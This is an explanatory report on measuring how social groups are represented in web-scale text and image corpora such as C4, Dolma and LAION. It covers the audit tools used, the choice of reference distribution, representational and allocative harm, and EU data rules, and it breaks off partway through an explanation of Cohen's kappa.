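# Measuring how social groups are represented in large text and image datasets, and what the measurements say about bias in trained models

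## Web-scale datasets and the people in them

Large AI models learn from text and images that developers collect from the web in bulk. Some social groups appear in this data far more often than others, or appear mostly beside certain topics. Researchers measure this unevenness because models may reproduce it and may harm people by doing so. Neither result is inevitable, and much of the research examines the extent to which each occurs.

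A web-scale dataset is an unstructured corpus, meaning a large collection of text or images gathered without labels or a fixed format. Older datasets relied on human annotators. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues note in *LAION-5B* (2022) that hand labelling kept MS-COCO, a well-known image dataset, to about 330,000 examples. Their web collection holds 5.85 billion captioned images, and nobody has recorded who is in them.

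### From a crawl to a corpus

Most of these corpora start with data from Common Crawl, an organisation that has run a web crawler since the late 2000s. A crawler is a program that visits pages, saves them and follows their links. Common Crawl publishes a snapshot roughly every month, and in 2022 each one covered around 3 billion pages. Much of a snapshot is useless for training, including menus, placeholder text and repeated legal notices, so building a corpus consists largely of removing text.

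*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, as training data for a language model called T5. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published a downloadable copy and described the filters used to build it from an April 2019 snapshot of the web in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The filters drop lines that lack closing punctuation or have fewer than three words. They also drop whole pages that have fewer than five sentences, contain any word on a list of "bad" words, or are rated by a language detector as less than 99% likely to be English. The snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens of English text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and about a ninth of that remained after filtering.

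Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its open OLMo language models, is larger and more varied. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) started with 25 web snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and kept only pages that a classifier scored as English, which removed 61.7% of the data. They then deleted paragraphs that recur across pages, mostly headers and navigation text. These two steps cut the data from 175 terabytes to 28. They also used rules to remove text that does not look like prose, and two classifiers to remove hateful or sexual sentences. They added code, scientific papers, Reddit posts, old books and Wikipedia, but web pages still supply about four-fifths of the tokens. Soldaini and colleagues are wary of the usual term "quality filter", because they call the criteria behind such rules "inherently ideological".

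LAION, a volunteer research group, built its datasets by pairing images on web pages with their alt-text, the short description that screen-reading software can speak aloud in place of an image. For the first release, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, discarded tiny images, very short texts and duplicates, then used OpenAI's CLIP model to check whether each text fitted its image. CLIP turns images and texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for items used in similar ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. LAION-400M excluded pairs that scored below 0.3. LAION-5B lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else, and this filter still removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidate pairs. Both releases consist of captions and links to images hosted on their original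 sites.

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, which is why, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most replications rely on LAION. But CLIP's scores determined what went into LAION, so the main open substitute for CLIP's training data still depends on data that outsiders cannot inspect.

| Corpus | Date of material | Size | Models trained on it |
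|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 snapshot | 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents | T5, Switch Transformer |
| Dolma | Web snapshots from 2020 to 2023, plus other sources | 3 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents | OLMo |
| LAION-400M | Released 2021 | 413 million image-text pairs | Open reproductions of CLIP |
| LAION-5B | Released 2022 | 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English | Stable Diffusion (on subsets), OpenCLIP models |

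### Searching for people without labels

An auditor can find out how many women are in a labelled dataset by counting the entries marked "woman", but web pages have no such labels. Even their authors are usually unknown, so Dodge and colleagues used the location of each page's server instead. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses from C4, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. For every 100 pages hosted in the United States, there were 3.4 hosted in India and 0.03 in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The true gap could be much smaller, because a server's location is a poor guide to the writer's. A Nigerian newspaper, for example, may rent space in an American data centre. Knowing where a text was written also doesn't establish who it is about, which is what most audits try to measure.

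The other obstacle is size. Nobody can read 365 million documents, and until recently each team that wanted to search a corpus built its own tools. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general tool, WIMBD, and applied it to ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes, including C4 and the English part of LAION-5B. WIMBD's search function uses an inverted index, which works like the index of a book. It lists the documents that contain each word, so a query does not have to reread the corpus. The counting function splits the corpus among many processors and adds up their tallies. When there are too many different items to hold in memory, such as every ten-word sequence, it stores short codes instead, which introduces a small error when different items share a code.

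These two operations let a researcher count the documents that mention "Muslim", or extract every sentence containing "she" and score its tone. Duplicate text affects how to read the results. Elazar and colleagues found that 1.25 billion of the 2.32 billion English LAION captions have exactly the same text as at least one other caption; "Front Cover" alone occurs about a million times. A group's share of all captions can therefore differ from its share of distinct captions, and an auditor has to say which share they are reporting.

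Images can't be searched for words the way text can. LAION-400M came with an index that takes a typed phrase and returns the images whose CLIP embeddings are nearest to it. This is convenient for browsing, but the results depend on how CLIP measures similarity as well as on what the dataset contains.

### The SoUnD framework

Auditors with a search tool still have to decide what to search for. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) organizes earlier audits into a plan built on three questions.

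- **Who is in the data?** This covers whether people appear at all, through faces or personal details, and then the signs of social identity: pronouns, dialect, skin tone, and identity terms, which are words such as "woman" or "Muslim" that name a group or mark membership of it.
- **What is in the data?** Here the auditor looks at content that would matter whoever appeared beside it, such as sexual or violent material, and at provenance: which sites, countries, languages and years the data comes from.
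- **How are the two associated?** The auditor crosses the first answer with the second, for instance by comparing the topics of documents that mention women with those of documents that mention men.

Measuring every possible combination would produce more results than anyone could use, so Díaz and colleagues advise starting with the general questions and narrowing down. In a demonstration on C4, they counted just under 50 million female pronouns and about 80 million male ones. To simplify the analysis, they used only the twenty most distinctive tokens of each document, so the ratio is probably more informative than the totals. They gave no figure for nonbinary people because they couldn't reliably tell singular "they" from plural. With the third question, they found skews that a pronoun count would miss, including links between old age and illness in C4 and between queer identity terms and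 sexual content in LAION-400M.

The framework also records whether each analysis uses the data directly or relies on a classifier. A pronoun count is direct because it needs only the words and a list of pronouns. A classifier is a model that predicts a property not recorded in the data, such as the topic of a document or the age of a person in a photograph. In an earlier version of the framework by Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023), pronouns and identity terms are measured directly, while dialect, topic and offensive speech need a classifier. Almost all image analyses need one too, even to detect whether a person is present.

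The distinction between direct counts and classifier estimates matters because classifiers make mistakes, and make more of them for some groups than for others. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of the women and 95% of the men in a set of 1,000 photographs, 300 of women and 700 of men. It will label 275 photographs as women, of which 240 are correct and 35 show men. The total is close to 300, but 60 women are counted as men, so any comparison of how women and men are shown will mix the two groups. Direct counts have faults too, since a word list can be incomplete or ambiguous, but anyone can read the list and see what it leaves out.

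### Data, model and harm

Discussions of bias often conflate three things that need separate evidence. The first is a statistic of the data, such as how often a group appears near unfavourable words. The second is a model's behaviour, such as favouring one group in its answers. The third is harm to a person who is insulted, misrepresented or refused something because of that behaviour.

Dodge and colleagues provide an example of the first two. They gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, 294,000 questions that each named people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver. Nothing in the questions supported either answer. Of the 15 ethnicities tested, "Jewish" was among those the model most often paired with favourable answers, and "Arab" was among those most often paired with unfavourable ones. The team then examined C4, the dataset on which T5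 was trained. In paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

The data and the model are skewed in the same direction, as one would expect if the data had shaped the model, but this doesn't prove that it did. UnifiedQA was also trained on question-answering datasets, and the skew could have come from those. The gap also varies by source within C4. It narrowed to 4.5 points in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles.

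Dodge and colleagues call the pattern a representational harm, the kind done by how a group is depicted. If an employer used such a model to screen applicants and it marked down those with Arab names, that would be an allocative harm, in which a system gives a group less of some good, here jobs. The experiment included no employers or applicants, so finding out whether anyone would lose a job this way would take a different study. Díaz and colleagues concede more generally that it is "not always clear" which distributions in a dataset cause harm downstream.

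### Correlation and R-squared

Claims about the link from data to model usually rest on a correlation. For each of, say, 50 occupations, a researcher records the share of women among people in that occupation in the training data and the share among the people a model generates for it. The correlation coefficient, written r, describes how closely the 50 points, one per occupation, follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no straight-line trend.

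R-squared describes how much of the variation the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the points to the line) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the points to their average)

The distances are vertical, so here they are errors in the predicted share of women. R² is 0 if the line predicts no better than the average would, and 1 if it predicts perfectly. With a single predictor, R² is the square of r, so a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation between occupations.

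Two cautions apply. A perfect correlation does not mean that the model copies the data. If women make up 10%, 20% and 40% of three occupations in the data and 5%, 10% and 20% in the output, r is exactly 1 although the model has halved their share every time. And correlation does not establish cause, because both numbers may follow some third thing. The cleaner test is to train two models that differ only in their data and compare them. Soldaini and colleagues did this when choosing Dolma's filters, with models of 1.2 billion parameters that they stopped early to save money, and they were comparing general performance rather than bias. For large models the cost is prohibitive for most researchers. (A comparison of two groups, like the one between "Jewish" and "Arab", cannot yield a meaningful r at all, since a straight line runs through any two points.)

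### What the leading laboratories disclose

Outside researchers cannot do any of this with the leading laboratories' training corpora, because the laboratories do not publish them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, found that training data is one of the subjects they disclose least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect changes to the index, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the new edition made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time.

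Since then, the European Union's AI Act has forced some disclosure by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued an *Explanatory Notice and Template* (2025) for these summaries, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker kept by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The lab grades each summary from A+ to F. OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+, and the small open developer Pleias got A+ for both. In *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), the lab complained that most providers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and that none lists the websites it crawled.

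California's training-data law, AB 2013, has produced little more detail. PYMNTS described the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general (*AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*, 2026). The law requires only high-level summaries, but xAI is challenging even that requirement, and Popular AI reported that its appeal was undecided in late November (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

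A summary of this kind may tell an auditor that a model was trained partly on Common Crawl, but no one can use it to count how often a pronoun appears in the training data. The evidence on who appears in training data therefore comes from open corpora, and much of it is old. C4's text dates from 2019 or earlier, and the LAION datasets date from 2021 and 2022. Díaz and colleagues list LAION-5B among several datasets deprecated after an audit, which in LAION-5B's case found child sexual abuse material. Many commercial developers say they use Common Crawl, so findings about it are probably relevant to part of what their models learned, but outsiders cannot tell how large that part is or how the developers' own filters changed it.

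## What it means to represent a group well or badly

Suppose an auditor reliably counts the pictures of some occupation in an open corpus and finds that women appear in 20% of them. Whether 20% is too few depends on what the auditor compares it with, and people who call a dataset "unrepresentative" often have different comparisons in mind.

### Senses of "representative"

In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) traced the history of the word "representativeness" and found no single precise meaning. Four of its uses are relevant to training data: a miniature of a population, a spread that covers every group, a typical case, and a person who speaks for others.

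The idea of a sample as a miniature of its population comes from statistics. In 1895 Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a sample, which he called an "approximate miniature", could stand in for a full count. As Chasalow and Levy point out, no sample can match its population in every respect, because it would also have to match every combination of traits. A sample with the right share of women and the right share of nurses might still have too few male nurses over sixty, so someone has to decide which traits matter.

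Coverage is a different aim, and a dataset that matches the population's proportions can fail at it. A group that makes up 1% of the population also makes up 1% of such a dataset, which may be too little for a model to learn from. Researchers use "representation bias" both for samples with the wrong proportions and for samples with the right proportions that still leave a small group with worse results. Buolamwini and Raji call a dataset "user-representative" when it contains each subgroup of users equally, which may mean oversampling the smaller ones.

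A case presented as typical can leave out people it is supposed to represent. Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for *Middletown*, their bestselling 1929 study of American life, partly because they wanted a city as representative as possible. They also wanted one with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and they left Black residents out of their results. Many readers still took the book as a portrait of the country. The same problem arises when someone asks an image model for "an American family", because any single picture leaves out most families.

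A person can speak for a group without resembling it. In the 1860s the US Department of Agriculture began to rely on volunteers to estimate the harvests around them, chosen because they had better judgement than their neighbours. It later asked farmers to report only on their own farms, and eventually switched to random samples. The new data resembled American farming more closely, but farmers had less of a relationship with the people collecting it. Similarly, a web corpus may contain a million sentences that mention Muslims, of which Muslims wrote very few.

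### The choice of reference distribution

Most audits concern the miniature or coverage. Either way, the auditor needs a reference distribution, which is the set of shares to compare the corpus against. Suppose women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation, and that out of 1,000 pictures of it, 200 show women and 800 show men.

| Standard | Pictures of women it calls for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics | 300 | 100 too few |
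| Equal shares | 500 | 300 too few |
| Reliable performance for every group | Enough to bring errors down for both | Depends on the model |

Women are underrepresented by 10 percentage points relative to labour statistics and by 30 relative to equality. (With only two groups, this gap equals the total variation distance, a general measure of how far a set of shares is from its reference.) Women can also be overrepresented by one standard and underrepresented by the other. If they held only 10% of the jobs, the same 200 pictures would be twice the number that matches labour statistics, but still 300 short of equality.

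Labour statistics also require the auditor to make decisions, even though they look like the neutral choice. The auditor has to pick a country and a year, but a corpus with captions in dozens of languages doesn't correspond to any single workforce. The statistics also describe who holds the jobs, whereas the pictures may come from advertisements or news stories about one famous practitioner.

Performance, by contrast, depends on how many examples of a group a dataset contains as well as the group's share of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error rate for each group is 1/√n, where n is the number of training pictures of that group. Real models don't follow a rule this simple, but as examples are added, their error rates usually fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

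- With 200 women and 800 men, the error rates are 7.1% and 3.5%.
- With 300 and 700, matching the workforce, they are 5.8% and 3.8%.
- With 500 and 500, both are 4.5%, so men do worse than before.
- With 800 of each, both are 3.5%, and nobody has lost anything except whoever paid for the extra pictures.
- With 20,000 women and 80,000 men, the original shares at a hundred times the size, they are 0.7% and 0.35%.

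A model can therefore work adequately for women even if their share of its training data is well below both half and their share of the workforce. It can also work less well for women than for men when the numbers are equal, if pictures of women are harder to learn from. The right standard depends on the purpose. Someone studying whether the web mirrors the workforce needs labour statistics, while someone building a tool to recognise people at work should mostly care about the tool's errors.

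### Representational and allocative harm

The purpose matters because different uses can harm people in different ways. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) uses a distinction between allocative and representational harm that was set out in *The Problem With Bias* (Barocas et al., 2017). Allocative harm occurs when resources or opportunities are distributed unfairly, as with the imagined job applicants with Arab names. Representational harm occurs when a system shows a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

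Representational harm takes several forms. Stereotyping spreads a negative generalisation, as when text repeatedly pairs "Arab" with terrorism. Denigration insults a group outright, for instance with a slur in a caption. Erasure leaves a group out, as happens to nonbinary people when a system has only two gender labels. A system can also misstate how common a group is, which is the form closest to the occupation example.

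Unequal performance is harder to classify because it can cause both representational and allocative harm. Blodgett and colleagues classify it as representational, but a person whose speech a system cannot understand also receives a worse service, which is an allocative harm in any ordinary sense. Several studies found that software for detecting toxic language rates tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than tweets without them. This may reinforce the view that the dialect is bad English, which would be a representational harm. If a platform deletes posts based on those ratings, speakers of the dialect also lose some of their access to the platform.

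Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm matters in its own right because language helps to keep social hierarchies in place, and not only because it might lead to allocative harm, as people often assume. On their view, a demeaning caption is wrong even if no one loses a job because of it.

### What a claim of bias has to state

Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems that were available by May 2020. They argue that calling a system's behaviour biased always means judging it to be bad, so an author should state what is harmful about it, how, to whom and why. They found that the motivation was vague or missing in 16% of the papers, and that 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias as a source of error instead. Thirty papers named allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

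Results are hard to compare when studies don't state which harm they are measuring. Researchers have used "racial bias" to describe embeddings that place African-American names nearer to unpleasant words, sentiment scores that change with the name in a sentence, and the toxicity ratings of tweets. The first two concern the people a text is about, while the third concerns the people who write it. A technique that fixes one of these problems may not help with another.

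For the occupation pictures, this requirement means replacing "women are underrepresented" with a fuller claim, such as that an image search showing mostly men may discourage girls from considering the career, which is unfair to them because it narrows their choices for no good reason. Experimenters can test whether skewed images have this effect by showing them to people and checking whether their beliefs or plans change. The claim also helps in choosing a reference to compare the images against, because matching the present workforce may not be enough to prevent discouragement.

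### Whether the number measures the right thing

After naming a harm, an auditor needs a number that measures it accurately. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use a method from the social sciences to check whether a number does this. A construct is something a researcher wants to study but cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. A measurement model links the construct to something observable, such as pupils' test scores, and every such link rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement.

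An example from American healthcare shows how much harm a plausible proxy can do. Hospitals used software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The developers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and used predicted costs as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Software that predicted costs perfectly could therefore still pass over people who needed help. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

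A measure should first be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results for similar inputs. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teaching effectiveness and 96 the following year, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, explains that random errors are a matter of reliability and systematic errors a matter of validity.

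Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) uses to check a measure of bias in search rankings. The table applies them to a hypothetical measure of women's visibility in an occupation, defined as the share of pictures of that occupation in which a classifier detects a woman.

| Aspect of validity | What it asks | A check on the share of pictures |
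|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | View a few hundred pictures and see whether the share seems about right |
| Content | Does the measure capture the whole construct? | See whether women are the subject of the picture or in the background |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Compare the classifier's labels with careful hand labels |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Test whether the classifier is really responding to hair length |
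| Predictive | Does it predict related things that were not part of it? | See whether it predicts how often a model trained on the pictures draws women |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already have reason to believe? | Test whether jobs with more women also have more pictures of women |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Watch whether developers add staged photographs to raise the score |

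Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so passing most of these checks makes a measure more credible but doesn't prove it valid. The type of failure also matters. According to *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a measure with poor validity may still capture some other bias well, while one with poor reliability may be based on a sound idea and need only better indicators.

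Some constructs have several legitimate meanings. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested" and argue that many disputes over its mathematical definition are disputes about values. They conclude that researchers must state which meaning they are using, not that such constructs are unmeasurable. "Well represented" is arguably contested in the same way. Two auditors who agree about what the pictures show may still disagree about whether the share of women should be 30% or 50%, and a better classifier can't resolve that because they disagree about the goal.

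### Counting before agreeing on a norm

All this may seem too much to ask of someone who only wants to know what is in a dataset. Knowing that a group makes up 20% of the data is equally useful to someone who wants the data to mirror the workforce and someone who wants equal shares, and neither can argue their case without it. Counting also reveals problems that nobody had thought to object to. Díaz and colleagues found the link between old age and illness in C4 by comparing topics across groups, without needing a theory of harm.

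Chasalow and Levy describe much the same dispute among epidemiologists. One author argued that representative data suits opinion polls and public health but is not a reasonable aim for a scientific study, which should look for causes. Others defended description as valuable science. The defenders of description seem right about training data, because outsiders often don't know what a dataset contains until someone examines it.

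Blodgett and colleagues' argument doesn't rule this out, because their survey covered bias in language systems and excluded studies that use such systems to measure social bias in text. But description still involves value judgments, because someone chooses the categories. An auditor who counts only "he" and "she", for example, will miss the absence of people referred to by other pronouns. Stronger terms should require more support. Reporting "20%" requires a clear account of what was counted, calling a group "underrepresented" also requires a reference distribution, and calling something "biased" requires identifying a harm.

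### Three hard cases

A group may appear often in a dataset and still be badly represented. Suppose one group makes up 5% of a population and 5% of the pictures, but 60% of its pictures are pornographic, compared with 5% of everyone else's. Its presence is proportionate, but its portrayal, meaning what the data shows about the group when it appears, is harmful. Adding more pictures of the same kind would make things worse. Deleting all the pornography would improve the group's portrayal but cut its share of the remaining pictures to about 2.2%. A single count can't measure both presence and portrayal, so an auditor has to report them separately.

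An accurate statistic can also help sustain a stereotype. Chasalow and Levy recount a case from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. The companies cited census figures showing higher mortality among Black Americans and argued that the difference was permanent. Activists won laws against the practice in several Northern states, starting in 1884. They argued that figures from the era of slavery could not represent Black Americans' future in freedom, and that equal treatment was a right even if the mortality gap lasted.

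The activists' arguments call for different responses when applied to a corpus. Newer data will help if the corpus is out of date, but better sampling won't help if it accurately reflects a workforce shaped by discrimination. In that case, the developer has to decide whether the model should reproduce the present. That decision depends on the use. A tool that estimates today's workforce should keep the 30%, but a developer has good reason to depart from it in a tool that illustrates a careers website.

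Some people would rather not be in the data. A 2019 workshop was titled "Please Don't Include Us", and Chasalow and Levy warn that the pursuit of representative data can lead to surveillance and exploitation, especially of those least able to resist. More photographs of a minority may make face recognition work better for its members and also make it easier for a hostile government to track them. A count can't distinguish a group that kept itself out of a dataset from one that collectors ignored, so low presence alone isn't evidence of a wrong. The auditor would have to find out what the group's members want, and they may disagree. In other cases, people want data that powerful institutions have little interest in collecting, such as figures on police brutality.

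### The EU rule on representative data

The EU's AI Act uses the contested word "representative" in its requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data for training, validating and testing these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary above the text omits "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty sound stricter than it is, but only the article is binding.

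Article 10 ties these qualities to the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and must take account of the relevant geographical and behavioural setting. The reference distribution is therefore the affected population, rather than the whole public or equal shares for each group. For a hiring tool in Portugal, American labour statistics would be a poor standard. The article sets no numerical threshold, and "sufficiently" allows either a proportional sample or deliberate oversampling of small groups.

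Providers must also examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find. They must state what they assume the data measures and represents, which is close to what Jacobs and Wallach recommend. According to Recital 67 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the purpose of good data is to make sure that a system works as intended and does not become a source of unlawful discrimination.

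The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards might define "sufficiently representative" more precisely, but according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

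The amendment also changed the rules on sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, which an auditor may need to check how a system treats each group. An exception in Article 10 used to let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and models under the same strict safeguards. For those other systems and models, the article permits the processing but states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

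Article 10 does not directly cover general-purpose models, the kind that developers train on web-scale corpora, because the Act regulates them in a separate chapter. Providers of these models must document where the training data came from and how they selected it. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires them to document "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable", but it doesn't require the data to be representative of any group.

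The rule may still reach these models indirectly. If a company builds a high-risk product on someone else's model, the company and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. But Article 10 doesn't specify whether the web pages used to train such a model count as training data for the finished product. If they do, a recruitment firm would have to vouch for billions of documents it has probably never seen. Otherwise, the duty covers only the data the firm adds, which excludes most of the material from which the system learned about social groups.

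## Finding social groups in unlabelled text and images

After choosing a reference distribution, an auditor still has to find the group in the data. Unlabelled text and images contain only indirect signs of who is in them, such as a word, a surname, a way of writing or a face. Searching by any of these signs misses some members of the group and includes some outsiders. If the group is small, the outsiders can outnumber the members.

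### Identity terms and pronouns

The simplest method is to list identity terms and count the documents that contain any of them as a whole word, so that "Roma" does not match "aroma". *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applied two such lists to 1,000 documents from the European Court of Human Rights. The ethnicity list, which included "Roma", "Kurdish" and "refugee", matched 136 documents. It left out nationality adjectives because nearly every judgment names the accused state, and including them would have counted about half the documents as being about a minority. The gender list matched 931, which left only 69 documents for comparison. A named-entity recogniser, a program that picks out the names of people, places and groups, cut the ethnicity count from 136 to 59, so the result depends on the matching rule as well as the list.

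People disagree about which words belong on a list of terms for social groups. For *NLPGuard* (2024), two experts reviewed the 400 words that a toxicity classifier treated as most toxic and marked those that refer to a protected characteristic. One marked 72 and the other 66, while ChatGPT marked 93. Words can also mean different things in different places. "Asian" usually means South Asian in Britain and East Asian in the United States, which is one reason Díaz and colleagues say auditors must adapt such measurements to the local setting.

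Many words for social groups have other meanings. "Black", for example, more often describes a car or a dress than a person. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) searched for 97 keywords, then asked a language model, Mixtral, whether each match referred to a social group in its context. Mixtral's judgments improved when it explained the usage before answering. The paper treated "unsure" as "no", which keeps out false matches but loses some real ones.

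Such checks cannot recover a word the writer left out. Writers tend to mention an identity when they think it is noteworthy, so a newspaper is more likely to write "a Black surgeon" than "a white surgeon". A term list will therefore undercount groups that writers treat as the default.

Pronouns avoid some of this because people writing in English use them whether or not gender is relevant. But they reveal only gender, and only in some languages. Turkish, for example, has a single pronoun for "he", "she" and "it".

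### Names, dialect and language models

Names are common in text, but associations between names and ethnicity learned in one place are a poor guide elsewhere. In 1849 the Spanish colonial government of the Philippines assigned surnames from a catalogue, and Reyes, Santos and Garcia are still common there. A program trained on American records would label many Filipinos as Hispanic.

Extracting names is also laborious. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audits CommonPool, another web-scraped image dataset. A program flagged names in captions and in text visible in the images. The auditors then discarded by hand any name that did not have exactly two words, along with fictional characters such as Peter Pan and historical figures such as George Washington. After a keyword search and more manual checking, they found 22 examples naming people who identify as LGBTQ+. The two-word rule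 made the work manageable, but it would have excluded people with longer names, such as Gabriel García Márquez, and the many Indonesians who have a single name.

Dialect classifiers detect patterns of grammar, spelling and vocabulary, which are evidence about the writer rather than the person described. They miss dialect speakers who write in the standard language, and they wrongly count dialogue in novels and quoted song lyrics as the writer's own dialect.

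Language models can take the whole passage into account. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could detect bias against a group in a text and identify which of nine characteristics it targeted, such as religion or disability. This is a narrower task than finding every mention of a group. The team combined twelve English datasets into a set of 46,781 texts, but first had to reconcile their labels. For example, one dataset classed bias against Arabs as racial and another as religious. The team classed it as racial, and classed bias against Jewish people as both racial and religious.

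One study compared prompting a large model with instructions and examples to fine-tuning smaller models on labelled texts. With ten examples in each prompt, Llama-3.1-70B missed about 5% of the biased texts but wrongly flagged 56% of the unbiased ones. A fine-tuned DeBERTa model missed about as many, wrongly flagged 23%, and took roughly a sixth of the time. Fine-tuned models had more trouble with texts that targeted gender and sexual orientation together. RoBERTa-large's miss rate on these texts differed by up to 44 percentage points from its rate on texts that targeted only one of the two, compared with 16 points for the prompted Llama. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

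### How Girrbach and colleagues labelled LAION-400M

Captions are even less reliable than running text. A photograph of a woman repairing a bicycle may have the caption "Spring sale, 20% off", so a search for words such as "woman" would miss it. The auditor has to detect people in the image itself and then classify them. Face detectors miss people who have turned away and some who are facing the camera. In CommonPool, only 119 of 139 examples that the auditors checked had the annotations needed to blur faces automatically.

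The classifiers below supply perceived attributes. A perceived attribute is a gender, race or age that an observer or program assigns from a person's appearance, rather than one the person states. Even perceived age can shift by years with make-up or lighting.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled perceived gender and race/ethnicity across the dataset in six steps. Their copy held 90.7% of the original image-text pairs because some linked images had disappeared from the web.

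1. An object detector, YOLO11, drew a box around each person. The team accepted boxes with a confidence as low as 25%, because they preferred false alarms to missed people, and obtained 277 million. An annotator checked 200 images and judged 82.5% of them correct. Another 10% had a box around something that was not human, and 7.5% had a person without a box.
2. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because tests on shrunken photographs showed that automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. About 200 million boxes remained.
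3. Three multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, labelled the people in 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from three models.
4. They trained a smaller, cheaper classifier on most of these and ran it on all 200 million boxes. It was 97.2% accurate on examples they had held back.
5. For race/ethnicity, they first searched the captions for country names and group terms, collecting a million boxes for each of seven categories. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. The classifier trained on these was about 87% accurate on held-back examples.
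6. Two people labelled 648 images, and the team compared their answers with the classifier's.

The caption search in the fifth step ignores capital letters, and its Middle Eastern list includes Turkey, Jordan and Georgia, so it will also have matched captions about turkey as food, Jordan basketball shoes and the US state of Georgia. Requiring the models to agree removes most such errors, but it also favours people who look typical of their group. The models' labels matched the caption's category for 33.5% of the "Black" boxes and only 2.7% of the "Latino" ones. The classifier therefore learned "Latino" from the small minority of these boxes that three models all labelled as Latino. The held-back examples came from the same pool, which probably helps explain why the classifier identified 91% of the Latino people in them. The human check in step six is better evidence because it did not require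 the models to agree on an image beforehand.

In that check, the classifier and the annotators never confused men with women. They disagreed mainly about when to answer "unclear" or "mixed", and the classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. The results for race/ethnicity were worse.

### What a kappa of 0.64 means

Two people who chose labels at random would still agree now and then. Cohen's kappa, written κ, allows for this:

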